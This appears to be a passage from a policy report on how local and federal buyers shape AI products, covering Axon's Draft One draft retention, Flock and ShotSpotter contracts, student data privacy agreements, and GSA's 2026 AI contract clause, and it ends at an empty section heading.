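For more than a year, police departments bought an AI tool from Axon that drafted police reports and then discarded the drafts. No department appears to have publicly made keeping the drafts a condition of purchase. In October 2025, California passed a law that required departments to keep the first draft, and two months later Axon added a way to keep it. Vendors that sell license-plate cameras and gunshot detectors to police have also responded to their customers, but lawmakers, journalists and auditors were pressuring those vendors at the same time.

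### Draft One and its optional safeguards

Axon's Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a written account. It does not analyze the video. The officer selects a recording, enters the type of incident and the charge level, and receives a draft with bracketed gaps where the audio lacked information. The officer then has to fill the gaps, correct mistakes and sign.

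In Heber City, Utah, the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). That mistake is easy to catch, but plausible ones are more dangerous because a tired officer could easily miss them in a report about a stranger. *SB 524* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the California law, describes a plausible mistake from medicine. An AI tool recorded a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

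Each department decides how hard to push its officers to check. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Setting unless the department changes it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer types his or her name under a statement of having reviewed the draft | Required, though the department can reword the statement | An officer can sign without reading |
| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On | An officer can enter a lower charge and try again; the log records this |
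| Absurd sentences that the officer must delete before submitting | Department must turn it on | Finding them does not require checking the facts |
| Minimum share of words changed, from 10% to 40% | Department must turn it on | Moving words counts as a change, and the department can choose a warning instead of a block |
| Header or footer disclosing the use of AI | Department must turn it on | Officers can delete it |
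| Keeping the original AI draft | Off | Covers only the version before the officer's edits |

The planted sentences, including one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels," are a useful test of whether an officer has looked at the draft. But an officer could delete them and still leave in the wrong suspect's name.

When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot watch the footage unless an administrator allows it. If a department overlooks this setting, officers could be certifying reports that they cannot compare with the video.

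Default settings probably matter most in small departments, which may never open the settings page after the first day. About three fourths of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and therefore very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

### The missing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 using public records from police departments and Axon's manuals. It found that when an officer copied the text into a report and closed the window, the draft disappeared, so nobody could later tell which sentences the software had written.

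Suppose a report says that a suspect "made a threatening gesture," but the officer testifies in court that there was no gesture. The officer can blame the software, and a defense lawyer can't show otherwise without the software's draft. Without the drafts, a police chief also can't learn how often officers correct the software or whether it keeps making the same mistake.

Axon chose not to store drafts. At a roundtable, the product manager for Draft One said this was because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers." The company defended the choice in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, saying that Draft One mirrored the way police already write reports, where only the approved version is saved. The comparison has some force, since nobody expects officers to keep every version of a report they type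 themselves. But an AI draft is the only record of what the AI contributed to the report.

The manager's remark suggests that police customers influenced the product toward keeping fewer records, the opposite of what procurement reformers hope for. EFF also obtained an email that an administrator at the police department in Frederick, Colorado, one of the first customers, sent to Axon after someone requested records about AI-written reports. The administrator joked that the department loved new toys only "until the public gets wind of them."

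Frederick's dealings with Axon also show that a small customer can get individual help from a vendor. In August 2024 a Politico journalist asked the department for reports written with Draft One, and staff could not identify them. Axon first replied that the software had no filter for this. It then disclosed that it tracked these reports internally, exported the list, and a few days later sent the department custom code for future searches. The department got this help only because a journalist had asked for the reports, and Axon gave the code only to Frederick.

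Other departments still had the problem in 2025. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required officers to include a disclosure sentence in each such report. By searching for that sentence, it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The office's own rule thus largely made up for the missing product feature.

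By March 2026, Axon's guide described a usage report covering all of a department's users, which EFF had not found in the earlier documentation. Requests from departments, EFF's criticism and the California bill could all have contributed to the change.

Local prosecutors also applied pressure, although they were not the buyers. The district attorney of Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose each use of Draft One, but Axon had not finished the disclosure feature when the city of Campbell introduced the tool. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, prosecutors refused to accept any AI-assisted police narrative. Their refusal makes the product nearly useless for criminal cases in the county, regardless of the terms of the police contract. This is a stronger threat than most departments could make, but the prosecutors did not ask for a specific change that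 Axon could deliver.

### What California's law changed

California's Senate Bill 524, signed on October 10, 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires a disclosure on each page of a police report written with AI, according to KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno. The officer must sign the report to confirm the facts. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, and must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it processed.

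Most of these duties fall on the police. The version that the Assembly committee analyzed in July required "the program" to maintain the audit trail, but the final text, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires the agency to do so. One duty binds the vendor directly, which is that it may use the information only for the agency's purposes or under a court order. Axon and its competitor Truleo had already said they restricted other uses unless a department opted in, so this part of the law mainly turned a company policy into an obligation. The committee had feared that less scrupulous competitors might drop such policies.

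The law still put pressure on Axon, because its customers could not easily comply using the existing product. After the signing, EFF said Axon could change Draft One, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. In the simple model described earlier, 60 agencies, each with a 20% chance of leaving, put $480,000 at risk. If a law makes leaving nearly certain, the figure approaches $2.4 million without any negotiation by the agencies.

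Axon released draft retention to US law enforcement customers on December 11, 2025. Axon (2025) wrote in its release notes that the feature "supports new legislation" requiring agencies to keep original drafts. The timing and this explanation make the law by far the most likely cause of the release. EFF and prosecutors had raised concerns earlier, but the product manager's remark shows that Axon had considered storing drafts and decided against it.

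The change may not have been very difficult. The public defenders who sponsored the bill had told legislators that Draft One could already meet every requirement if its settings were changed. They seem to have been wrong about retention, since Axon had to add it. But a June document on Draft One's editing process (Axon, 2025) describes comparing the AI draft with the officer's final report. If Axon could already make that comparison, it had access to both texts at some point and mainly needed to store one of them for the customer.

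The California Police Chiefs Association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents officers, had both opposed the bill, while Los Angeles County's Board of Supervisors supported it. Local government was therefore divided, and the people most directly involved in buying the technology mostly favored fewer requirements.

### Did the change reach other states?

Axon made draft retention available to state and local police throughout the United States, but not to customers in other countries. A department in Minnesota can now keep its drafts because California passed a law. The law gave departments outside California only the option, since the setting was still off by default when Axon revised the guide in May 2026. Axon says it leaves the setting off because a department should first update its policies and retention schedules, which is sensible for existing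 customers.

If a department leaves the draft-retention setting off, its drafts will still disappear. Nobody appears to have published a count of departments outside California that have turned it on. Axon's software logs each change to the setting, so researchers could request those log entries from a sample of departments in states without a retention law. If few had turned it on, California's law would have changed Axon's product but had little effect on police practice elsewhere.

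The option to keep drafts has some effect even when a department does not use it. Before December 2025, a department asked to keep drafts could answer that the software did not allow it. Now a city council, prosecutor or judge can ask why the department has not turned the setting on. MPR News' *Here's how one Twin Cities police department is using AI* (2025) reports that three Minneapolis-area departments used Draft One and that some prosecutors and civil rights advocates had concerns. Those critics can now make a more practical demand than they could a year earlier.

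Other states can also copy California's requirement more cheaply because Axon has already paid for the feature, but so far their rules differ. According to EFF, Utah's law requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification of accuracy but does not require drafts to be kept. The research organization CNA (2026) compared police AI rules in four early-adopting states and found that each took a different approach, with Texas stressing public disclosure and due process.

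The new feature leaves gaps in the record even in California. Axon saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report, but not the edited versions in between. It also does not save what an officer typed or dictated to help the software. If a draft says that a suspect was "aggressive," a reader cannot tell from the saved copy whether the word came from the AI or from the officer's notes.

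Departments can also set retention up wrongly. One option deletes a draft when the department deletes the linked recording. If a department keeps reports for ten years and recordings for three, the option would delete drafts seven years earlier than California's rule allows. Axon tells departments in this position not to use the option, but a department could miss the instruction.

### License-plate readers and limits on searches

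Flock Safety sells license plate cameras and a network that lets police search one another's data. A department can use the network to follow a stolen car across city and state lines, but it can also expose residents' movements to agencies their own city would not have chosen to help.

Local officials began asking for tighter limits after a series of news reports. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched the license plate camera network on behalf of federal immigration officers, and that a Texas sheriff's office had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. In June, the Illinois secretary of state said police in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, had shared data with the Texas office in violation of state law, which forbids sharing plate data for abortion or immigration enforcement.

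Flock cut off some out-of-state agencies from Illinois data and announced a filter to reject searches whose stated reason involved abortion or immigration in states that prohibit such searches. In August, after Illinois officials found that US Customs and Border Protection had accessed the state's data, Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had communicated poorly about the programs.

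Several cities were ending their camera programs in the same months. Austin, Texas, let its program lapse in June, and the Illinois suburbs of Oak Park and Evanston moved to end their contracts in August. Cambridge, Massachusetts, followed in December. In early 2026, Mountain View, California, switched off its cameras after learning that outside agencies had searched its data without the city's permission.

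Most of these decisions came too late to have caused Flock's first changes. The June filter followed the Illinois investigation and closely matched Illinois law, so state law and press coverage probably prompted it. Cancellations may have contributed to the later changes, but by then members of Congress were also pressing the company. Two House Democrats opened an inquiry in August, and in October Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote that communities could not rely on Flock's safeguards and should consider removing the cameras.

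When a city leaves Flock, the company loses more than the city's fee. The city's cameras also leave a network that other customers pay to search, which makes the network less valuable to neighboring cities. But leaving is also hard for the city, because its police lose access to other customers' cameras. This may explain why some cities canceled after privacy scandals while many others only reviewed their sharing settings.

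Flock's pause on federal pilots affected every customer, but its filter protected drivers only where state law already prohibited such searches. The filter also relied on the reason the officer typed. Entering "immigration" could trigger it, but entering "investigation" might not. A city that wanted stronger protection would need to restrict which agencies could search its data and check the log to make sure the restriction worked.

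### What a gunshot detector guarantees

Cities that buy ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system from the company SoundThinking, have typically obtained a contractual promise that it will detect and correctly locate 90% of outdoor gunshots. Microphones pick up loud bangs, software estimates where they came from, and company staff listen to the recordings before alerting the police.

The guarantee concerns missed shootings. Police officers also care about how many alerts involve gunfire, because each alert sends officers into a neighborhood expecting an armed person. Suppose a city has 100 known shootings in a month. The system detects 92 of them but sends 700 alerts, and police find no sign of gunfire for the other 608. The vendor has met its 90% target, yet police have confirmed only 13% of the alerts.

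In June 2024, the New York City Comptroller published an audit of the police department's ShotSpotter contract. The system generally met the contract's 90% standard, which did not count unconfirmed alerts against the vendor. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, for example, officers responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 13%.

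In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 through May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of their responses. SoundThinking, ShotSpotter's vendor, has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but it uses a different measure. Its figure depends on police telling the company about errors, so an alert at which officers find nothing can still count as correct if nobody reports it.

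The auditors' percentages also don't measure how often the system was wrong. Many of the unconfirmed alerts could have been real gunshots, because a shooter may drive away with the shell casings or officers may search the wrong side of a building. The Chicago report was not designed to measure accuracy. A city could learn more by firing blanks at secret times and places to test detection, and by playing recordings of fireworks and backfiring trucks to test for false alarms. The contract would need one limit for missed gunshots and another for false alarms.

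Neither audit appears to have led SoundThinking to guarantee a minimum share of confirmed alerts. The company would have good reason to resist, since that share would depend partly on how carefully officers searched. But the audits informed a public argument about the product's value, and Chicago stopped using it in September 2024 after Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against it, decided not to keep it. The loss of this large contract did not change the standard guarantee for other cities. That guarantee was enforceable, but it gave buyers less than they might have expected because it measured the vendor's best result.

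### Serving buyers who want opposite things

Police departments disagree about safeguards, and many have practical reasons for wanting fewer. Draft One's main selling point is speed, and Axon's chief executive has suggested that the tool could free up a quarter of an officer's time. Requiring officers to rewrite 40% of each draft would reduce any time saved. The only randomized trial that the California committee could cite found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports.

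Officers in Lafayette complained about time as well as errors when they tested Form One, a simpler Axon tool that fills in names and addresses. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the corrections. Axon said the city had early access to an unfinished product. Better accuracy would have served both officers and the public here, since a tool that got names right would also save time. Retaining drafts, by contrast, adds to the department's storage needs and legal exposure, while most of the benefit goes to defendants and courts.

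Optional settings let a vendor avoid choosing between its customers. Suppose 200 departments would leave Axon if its software could not keep drafts, and 300 would leave if it always kept them. Either fixed design would lose customers, but a switch would keep all 500. The switch would also weaken the influence the 200 might have had on everyone else's product, because they would have no reason to press further once they had their safeguard. The other 300 would carry on as before. People named in police reports, whom the safeguard protects, have no say in the setting because they are not Axon's customers.

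The police case for local discretion still deserves weight. The Peace Officers Research Association argued that a disclosure on every page would make reports look unreliable even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar. It also feared that courts or supervisors would treat an honest filing mistake as misconduct, and that the state would not pay for the extra training and storage. Those costs would strain a department of eight officers more than the Los Angeles Police Department. No single configuration would suit every department, because departments work with different prosecutors, who may refuse AI-assisted reports, require a disclosure or have no policy.

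Crump's argument for fitting surveillance rules to local conditions applies to some of these settings. A town might reasonably allow AI drafts for stolen bicycles and forbid them for domestic violence, and Axon's menu of incident types lets it do that. There is much less reason for towns to differ on whether they keep the first draft, because a defendant needs it as much in Indiana as in California. A department that deletes the draft saves itself trouble but deprives the defendant of evidence.

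Default settings offer a compromise. Axon blocks AI drafts for felonies and arrests by default, and the software logs the change if a department allows them, so somebody has to take responsibility for removing the protection. Buyers could ask for draft retention to be on by default too, with any change logged. Axon leaves it off to give departments time to revise their policies, but that reason hardly applies to new customers, which have to write a policy for the tool anyway.

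## Case reports from school districts

Since 2016, US school districts and their software vendors have signed more than 222,000 standard privacy agreements, by the Student Data Privacy Consortium's own count. The consortium, a network of districts, state bodies and vendors, publishes the National Data Privacy Agreement, which is probably the best example of local buyers creating a common standard. The agreement controls what a vendor may do with student data, but it does not require an AI tutor to give correct answers.

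### How one district's terms reach others

The consortium first tried a single set of clauses, but schools and states wanted their own versions. Thirteen states later had agreements so similar that the consortium set out to write a national one, according to *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), a usage guide from the consortium's parent organization, Access 4 Learning. Vendors had a reason to help, because each of more than 13,000 districts could otherwise ask for its own contract.

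Version 2.2 came out in November 2025, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*, an online summary. The lawyer Mark Williams and members of the consortium wrote the text, *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, which sets these main duties:

| Subject | Vendor's duty | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Use student data only to provide the service or follow the district's instructions | May use de-identified data to improve its products, even after the agreement ends |
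| Advertising | No sale of student data and no targeted advertising | Ads based only on the current page or search do not count as targeted |
| Security | Audit at least once a year and share the report on request | District must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the vendor may redact the report |
| Breach | Notify the district within 72 hours | The clock starts when the vendor confirms the breach |
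| Deletion | Delete student data within 60 days of termination | Does not cover de-identified data |

Student data includes anything the vendor infers about a student, and it belongs to the district. This closes the gap that Fergusson found in Aisera's state chatbot agreement.

When a vendor signs the standard version of the agreement with one district, it must also sign a general offer (Exhibit E) that extends the same terms to other districts in the state. Another district can then sign the offer and get the same protection without negotiating. In an earlier version, the Student Data Privacy Consortium let vendors withdraw the offer from future districts if privacy law or the product changed materially.

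A district can insist on different terms, but other districts can join its agreement only if the state alliance has approved the changes. Otherwise, the vendor has to sign a separate agreement with each district. This discourages the kind of piecemeal editing that weakened the GovAI Coalition's vendor agreement.

Contract terms can also spread from one state to another. In June 2025 the school district of Perrysburg, Ohio, entered into an agreement using a form designed for ten states. Wilson Language (2026), a publisher of reading programs, has posted a Colorado agreement that reuses those terms and adds a state supplement.

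In his *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee*, Wallis (2026), a Vermont district's technology director, puts the national total at over 275,000. The consortium's figure may be lower because it is older. Both totals include districts that joined an existing agreement. In Utah, researchers found 911 original agreements and 2,251 sign-ons, so about 70% of the documents needed no new negotiation.

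The consortium estimates that its agreements have saved over $111 million in legal fees. It assumes that each agreement would otherwise have taken a lawyer on each side an hour at $250. Many small districts would probably have just accepted the vendor's terms, so they gained protection rather than savings.

### How AI entered the agreement

Version 2.2 has no clause on AI, accuracy or bias testing. Under its procedure for new features, a vendor that wants the agreement to cover a new module or capability sends the district an addendum, and the district has 30 days to object in writing. If it doesn't object, the addendum becomes part of the agreement. Wallis's district uses over 110 software tools, so its staff could easily miss a notice.

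The rule on de-identified data also matters more for AI than for older software. It lets vendors use such data for research and product development, which appears to permit training a model on student essays once anything that could identify the students is removed.

California added an AI form to its version of the agreement. The *AI Addendum* (2024), from California IT in Education (CITE), lists 16 types of AI, eight purposes and 11 kinds of student data for vendors to tick. A vendor of essay-grading software would tick "Automated Grading and Feedback," and the district would learn that the software grades essays but not how often it gets the grade wrong. Another box covers data that the vendor feeds into a model, including for training, but ticking it only discloses the practice and does not forbid it.

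In Maryland, Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* goes further by requiring existing and new vendors to describe which models they use, where the training data came from and how they improve the model. A small vendor that builds on another company's model may be unable to say where the training data came from, as Kuehnert and colleagues found with the FactSheet.

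Teachers have tried to set terms for AI companies without buying anything. The *NAfAI School AI Privacy Standards*, backed by the American Federation of Teachers, bar companies from using records of how people use a product to train generative models or profile students. Education Week (2026) reports that Microsoft and Anthropic pledged to follow the union's guidelines. In August, however, Anthropic clarified that teachers who upload student work might still violate federal privacy law. A district therefore still needs its own agreement and rules for staff.

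### What tests in Utah found

Utah is one of the few places where researchers have checked whether vendors keep these promises. For *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025) tested 100 educational apps. They used each app for 15 to 20 minutes, posing as a student under 13, and recorded what data it sent and to whom. Of the 85 apps with a consortium agreement, 44 (52%) collected at least one kind of data that the agreement did not permit. Eleven shared at least one such item with a third party.

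Some of these violations were probably paperwork errors. The average Utah agreement listed only three kinds of data, and a few listed none, so even collecting a username could count as a violation. A vendor might have ticked the wrong boxes or updated the app after signing. The advertising results are harder to excuse. Keith and colleagues found that 36% of apps sent data to advertising companies, and one app sent data to 54 of them. Many vendors replied that their student versions had no advertising, but it was unclear whether schools used only those versions.

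The researchers did not choose the apps at random, so the 52% figure may not hold for all apps. The study also cannot show whether the agreements reduced data collection, because nobody had tested the same apps before the vendors signed them.

Keith and colleagues then spent ten months discussing the results with vendors, most of which responded well. Vendors that responded adequately could keep their names out of the report. Some changed their settings, while others explained the result or signed a new agreement. A new agreement may permit what the app already collects, so resolving a case did not necessarily improve privacy.

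At least one app looked better on a second test. In the first test it sent data to nine recipients, eight of them advertising companies, and in the second it collected no student data. If the vendor changed the app itself, schools outside Utah benefited too. The threat of publicity probably helped, as did the state's backing for the testing and follow-up. A single district would struggle to do the same. Provo's school district alone reported 2,386 apps in 2023, while 12 other districts and charter schools reported none.

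### The Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, had far more money and legal help than most districts. In 2023 it hired AllHere, a startup, to build a chatbot called Ed under a contract worth up to $6 million. Ed was meant to use the district's records to guide each student, and officials promised to protect that data. The district launched Ed in March 2024. By mid-June AllHere had furloughed most of its staff for lack of money, and the district soon switched Ed off. It had paid the company about $3 million.

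A former AllHere engineer told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot had put students' personal information into prompts that did not need it, shared it with outside companies and processed some of it abroad. He said this broke the district's data rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) cites the case as an example of a vendor misusing student data.

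The district's inspector general opened an investigation, and AllHere filed for bankruptcy. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that she had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the company had earned about $11,000, and that she had exaggerated its list of school customers.

Los Angeles could specify the product in detail because AllHere was building it for the district. But a privacy clause works only if the company still has staff to carry it out and money to pay damages. The district might have lost less if it had checked AllHere's accounts, tied payments to working features and tested before launch what data the chatbot sent to other companies. A former employee made the alleged data problems public after the company had collapsed.

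### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool sells a system in which many districts keep enrollment records, grades and medical alerts. AI tools for schools often draw on the same kinds of records, though the system itself is not mainly an AI product. In December 2024 a hacker used a stolen password to enter the company's support portal and copied records from districts across the United States and Canada. Prosecutors later said the data covered more than 60 million students and about 10 million teachers. For some people it included Social Security numbers or medical information.

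Districts had different contracts with PowerSchool, but many standard school agreements already required notice of a breach within 72 hours. PowerSchool discovered the intrusion on December 28 and told customers on January 7. Whether this delay broke a particular agreement depends on when the company confirmed the breach and whether a police investigation justified waiting.

In November 2025 the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta found that school bodies had left privacy and security terms out of their contracts with PowerSchool and had not properly monitored its safeguards. A yearly audit helps only if someone at the district reads it and asks, for example, who can use the support portal to export student records.

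Districts could do little once the data was stolen. PowerSchool paid a ransom for a promise to delete the stolen files, but several districts received new extortion threats in May 2025. The company offered identity protection to the people affected, and some districts sued. A district could also switch vendors, but moving years of student records is slow and would not recover the stolen copies.

The national agreement would have given districts limited help with the cost. Version 2.2 lets a district terminate if the vendor breaks the terms, but it does not expressly require the vendor to pay for a breach it caused. It lets the vendor ask for its costs when the district caused the breach. A district that wants to recover its own costs from a vendor that caused a breach has to put that in its main contract or rely on state law.

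After the breach, PowerSchool tightened passwords and access to the portal for all its customers. This is spillover, but a criminal attack prompted it rather than a contract clause.

### Buying and pausing in 2026

Sequeira (2026) reports in *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what's worth buying* that schools now spend billions of dollars on AI. Districts vet many of the products on their own, and some officials feel overwhelmed by the choice. The Federation of American Scientists says many districts cannot evaluate vendors' claims or negotiate protective contracts, even though some products cost tens of millions of dollars.

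Schools also lack good evidence about whether the products work. *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026) describes the research on how AI can help students as extremely limited. A later article, *Schools struggle to measure how much AI experiments are helping* (Gaines, 2026), reports that many schools trying AI find it hard to tell whether it helps or harms students. A district that cannot measure learning gains would struggle to require a minimum gain in a contract.

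New York City, which has the largest school system in the country, decided to pause AI adoption in its schools. The city published its first AI guidelines for schools in March 2026, but they restricted nothing, according to Hidalgo's *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (2026). Parents organized against the guidelines. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter to the mayor objecting that the guidance had not sufficiently involved parents and teachers or addressed student privacy (GovTech, *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption*, 2026).

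On September 2 the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, who number nearly 600,000, about two thirds of the system. The city dropped more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features turned off, including the reading tutor Amira and products from the publisher HMH. Up to 50,000 high school students may use five approved tools in pilots. The city also promised a report on the moratorium and the pilots, according to the announcement reposted in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

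Hidalgo credits parents with forcing the decision, and the council's majority probably made it easier. The effect on vendors is less clear. The city is reviewing all its school technology and will bar tools that are not critical to learning, but that criterion does not include an error rate or safety test that a vendor could meet to win back the business. Other districts now know they can ask to have AI features switched off, as the city did. Nobody appears to have reported a vendor changing its product for other customers because of the moratorium.

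The moratorium does not bind the rest of New York State. In June, Patrick Fogarty had argued in GovTech's *New York Schools Need Statewide AI Guidelines* (2026) that districts were making hundreds of separate decisions about AI, which could lead to hundreds of different lasting practices. The city's pause was another separate decision. Shared policy language would not fully solve this problem if districts could ignore it. Montana districts, for example, have adopted shared AI policy language unevenly.

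New York's districts are better coordinated on privacy. The Student Data Privacy Consortium's *Agreement Types for New York* includes a "Declined" category for vendors that reached no agreement with a district and whose products the district does not use. If districts record refusals consistently, other districts can see before negotiating which vendors would not accept the terms.

### A very large district and a small one

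New York City and Wallis's district, Mount Mansfield in Vermont, show how differently size can work:

| | New York City | Mount Mansfield, Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Central department that can review tools for the whole system | Technology director and curriculum staff, with outside privacy lawyers |
| Source of leverage | About 900,000 students | Shared terms that many vendors have already accepted |
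| Reported outcome | More than 38 programs dropped or AI features switched off | Signed privacy agreements, including one with a general software company |

Mount Mansfield pays a nonprofit cooperative $1 per student a year to negotiate its agreements and watch for breaches and changes in vendors' terms. A district of 2,500 students would pay $2,500, far less than a privacy lawyer's salary. Corel, whose graphics software is not made specifically for schools, signed the standard agreement with the district in 2023. A small district would have had little chance of persuading such a company to negotiate a contract from scratch.

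Before buying, the district also has teachers and curriculum staff judge whether a tool is useful, then tries it with a small group. This may catch a bad product, but each district has to repeat the work because the shared agreement has no place to record the results. Wallis acknowledges that some other Vermont districts have weaker oversight.

New York City, unlike Mount Mansfield, can drop a vendor and immediately deprive it of its largest school customer. It has used that power to protect its students from products it does not trust. Los Angeles also had great leverage in theory, but used it to order a custom product from a weak company.

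### Why privacy terms spread and testing did not

Privacy terms had a legal basis before AI arrived. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a federal law, generally requires parents' consent before a school releases a student's records. Certain exceptions let schools share records with a vendor without that consent, and the national agreement uses one that treats the vendor as a school official under the district's direct control. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* that federal law and many state laws require specific contract terms or protections.

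State laws can be more direct. Connecticut requires a written contract whenever a district shares student data with a contractor (State of Connecticut, 2022). The Louisiana Department of Education's *Data Sharing Agreements* describes a similar requirement for vendors under state contracts and lets school systems opt into the state's agreements. A technology director in such a state can truthfully tell a vendor that the district cannot legally share data without a contract. In the simple model described earlier, the law makes a district more likely to walk away and gives thousands of districts a reason to ask for much the same thing.

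But a legal duty alone does not make a contract clause spread. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, AI that affects discipline or eligibility can also fall under federal civil rights laws, yet no bias-testing clause has spread among districts as the privacy agreement has. This may be because privacy laws often require a district to have a contract and specify what goes in it, while civil rights laws forbid discrimination but mostly leave the district to work out how to test for it.

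Cost and ease of checking probably matter too. A promise not to sell student data applies equally well to a spelling game and a graphics program, and researchers can look for violations by recording network traffic for 20 minutes. Accuracy needs a different test for each type of product. In Baltimore County, an AI security camera mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Neither a privacy agreement nor tests of an essay grader would help a school avoid that error.

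The union's standards suggest that vendors will accept some privacy terms even when no law or purchase requires them, which supports the cost explanation. Researchers could distinguish the cost explanation from the legal one by comparing how quickly districts adopted the agreement in states that already required written contracts and in states that did not. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

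If both explanations are partly right, a state that wants testing to spread should start with a type of product that educators can agree on how to test. Automated reading assessments are a good candidate, because a school can compare the software's score with a trained teacher's score for the same child. The state could require vendors to report the difference by grade and home language, and the consortium could add the result to the agreement that districts already sign.

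## Central purchasing rules and central standards

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal government's central buyer, took less than eight months in 2026 to bring a contract clause for AI (552.239-7001) from its first public draft to its effective date. The March draft would have overridden vendors' own limits on how the government could use their products. The final version, effective October 19, mostly protects government data.

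### The March draft

On March 6, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. Companies on the schedule would have had 60 days to accept the new terms or lose their place, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

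Many of the terms resemble what cities ask for. Vendors could not train models on government data, had to log any human access to it, and had to delete it when the contract ended. They had to give the government a way to intervene in the system's work and a summary of the steps behind its outputs. They had to report security incidents within 72 hours and make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before retiring the old one. The government could test a product at any time with benchmarks it kept secret, which makes it hard for vendors to prepare for the tests but also hard for them to dispute the results.

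Two other terms worked in the opposite direction. Vendors had to license their AI to the government "for any lawful Government purpose," and their products could not refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. The clause overrode any conflicting terms of service from the vendor. The draft did not require vendors to retrain their models, so Baker Botts concludes that it targeted the instructions, content filters and use restrictions that vendors add around a model.

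An agency that considered it lawful to have a chatbot guess which benefits applicants were mentally ill could have demanded an answer even if the vendor's filter blocked the request. Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks in GSA’s draft AI procurement* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation raised similar possibilities, including loyalty screening of employees. In *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Venable asked what would happen if a contractor and the government disagreed about whether a purpose was lawful.

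In joint comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) called the draft's likely result "the worst of both worlds." They argued that it would force vendors to remove safeguards and deter responsible companies from selling to the government. They supported the draft's strict limits on human access to data in principle, but thought these could stop a vendor from noticing that its system had begun to malfunction.

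The draft also required vendors to make commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" from a July 2025 executive order. The principles called for truthful answers and banned manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion." Baker Botts warned that the government might treat a company's ordinary tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology. A city would need such a test to learn whether software wrongly flags Spanish speakers more often than English speakers.

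Some critics wanted GSA to start again, but the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) asked it to refine the "any lawful" license and keep the channel agencies could use to report problems. It also suggested opening that channel to affected communities.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

GSA published the draft the same week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that designation, which came after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had reportedly given the company an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes," according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude, and nearly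 a dozen quickly did. GSA removed the company from its schedule. Anthropic sued on March 9.

A vendor that turns down a city loses one customer, but when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, it also lost civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute. Few local buyers could threaten a vendor with a loss of that size, even by acting together. The Pentagon used its threat to ask for fewer safeguards. Anthropic still refused, but other vendors could see how much business they might lose if they did the same.

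The dispute over the Pentagon's demand was probably not the only reason for the GSA draft. GSA dated the draft clause February 2026, so it had probably begun writing before the designation, and it was also carrying out White House guidance from the previous December. The wording is close to the Pentagon's demand, however, and Baker Botts describes the draft as turning that demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

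The case gives one argument for having many separate buyers. A vendor that refuses to drop a safeguard for a central buyer can still sell to states, cities and private companies that want the safeguard or don't mind it. If every public body in the country bought through GSA, Anthropic would have lost far more business by refusing. But separate public buyers also find it harder to impose a safeguard that vendors dislike.

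### What changed in June

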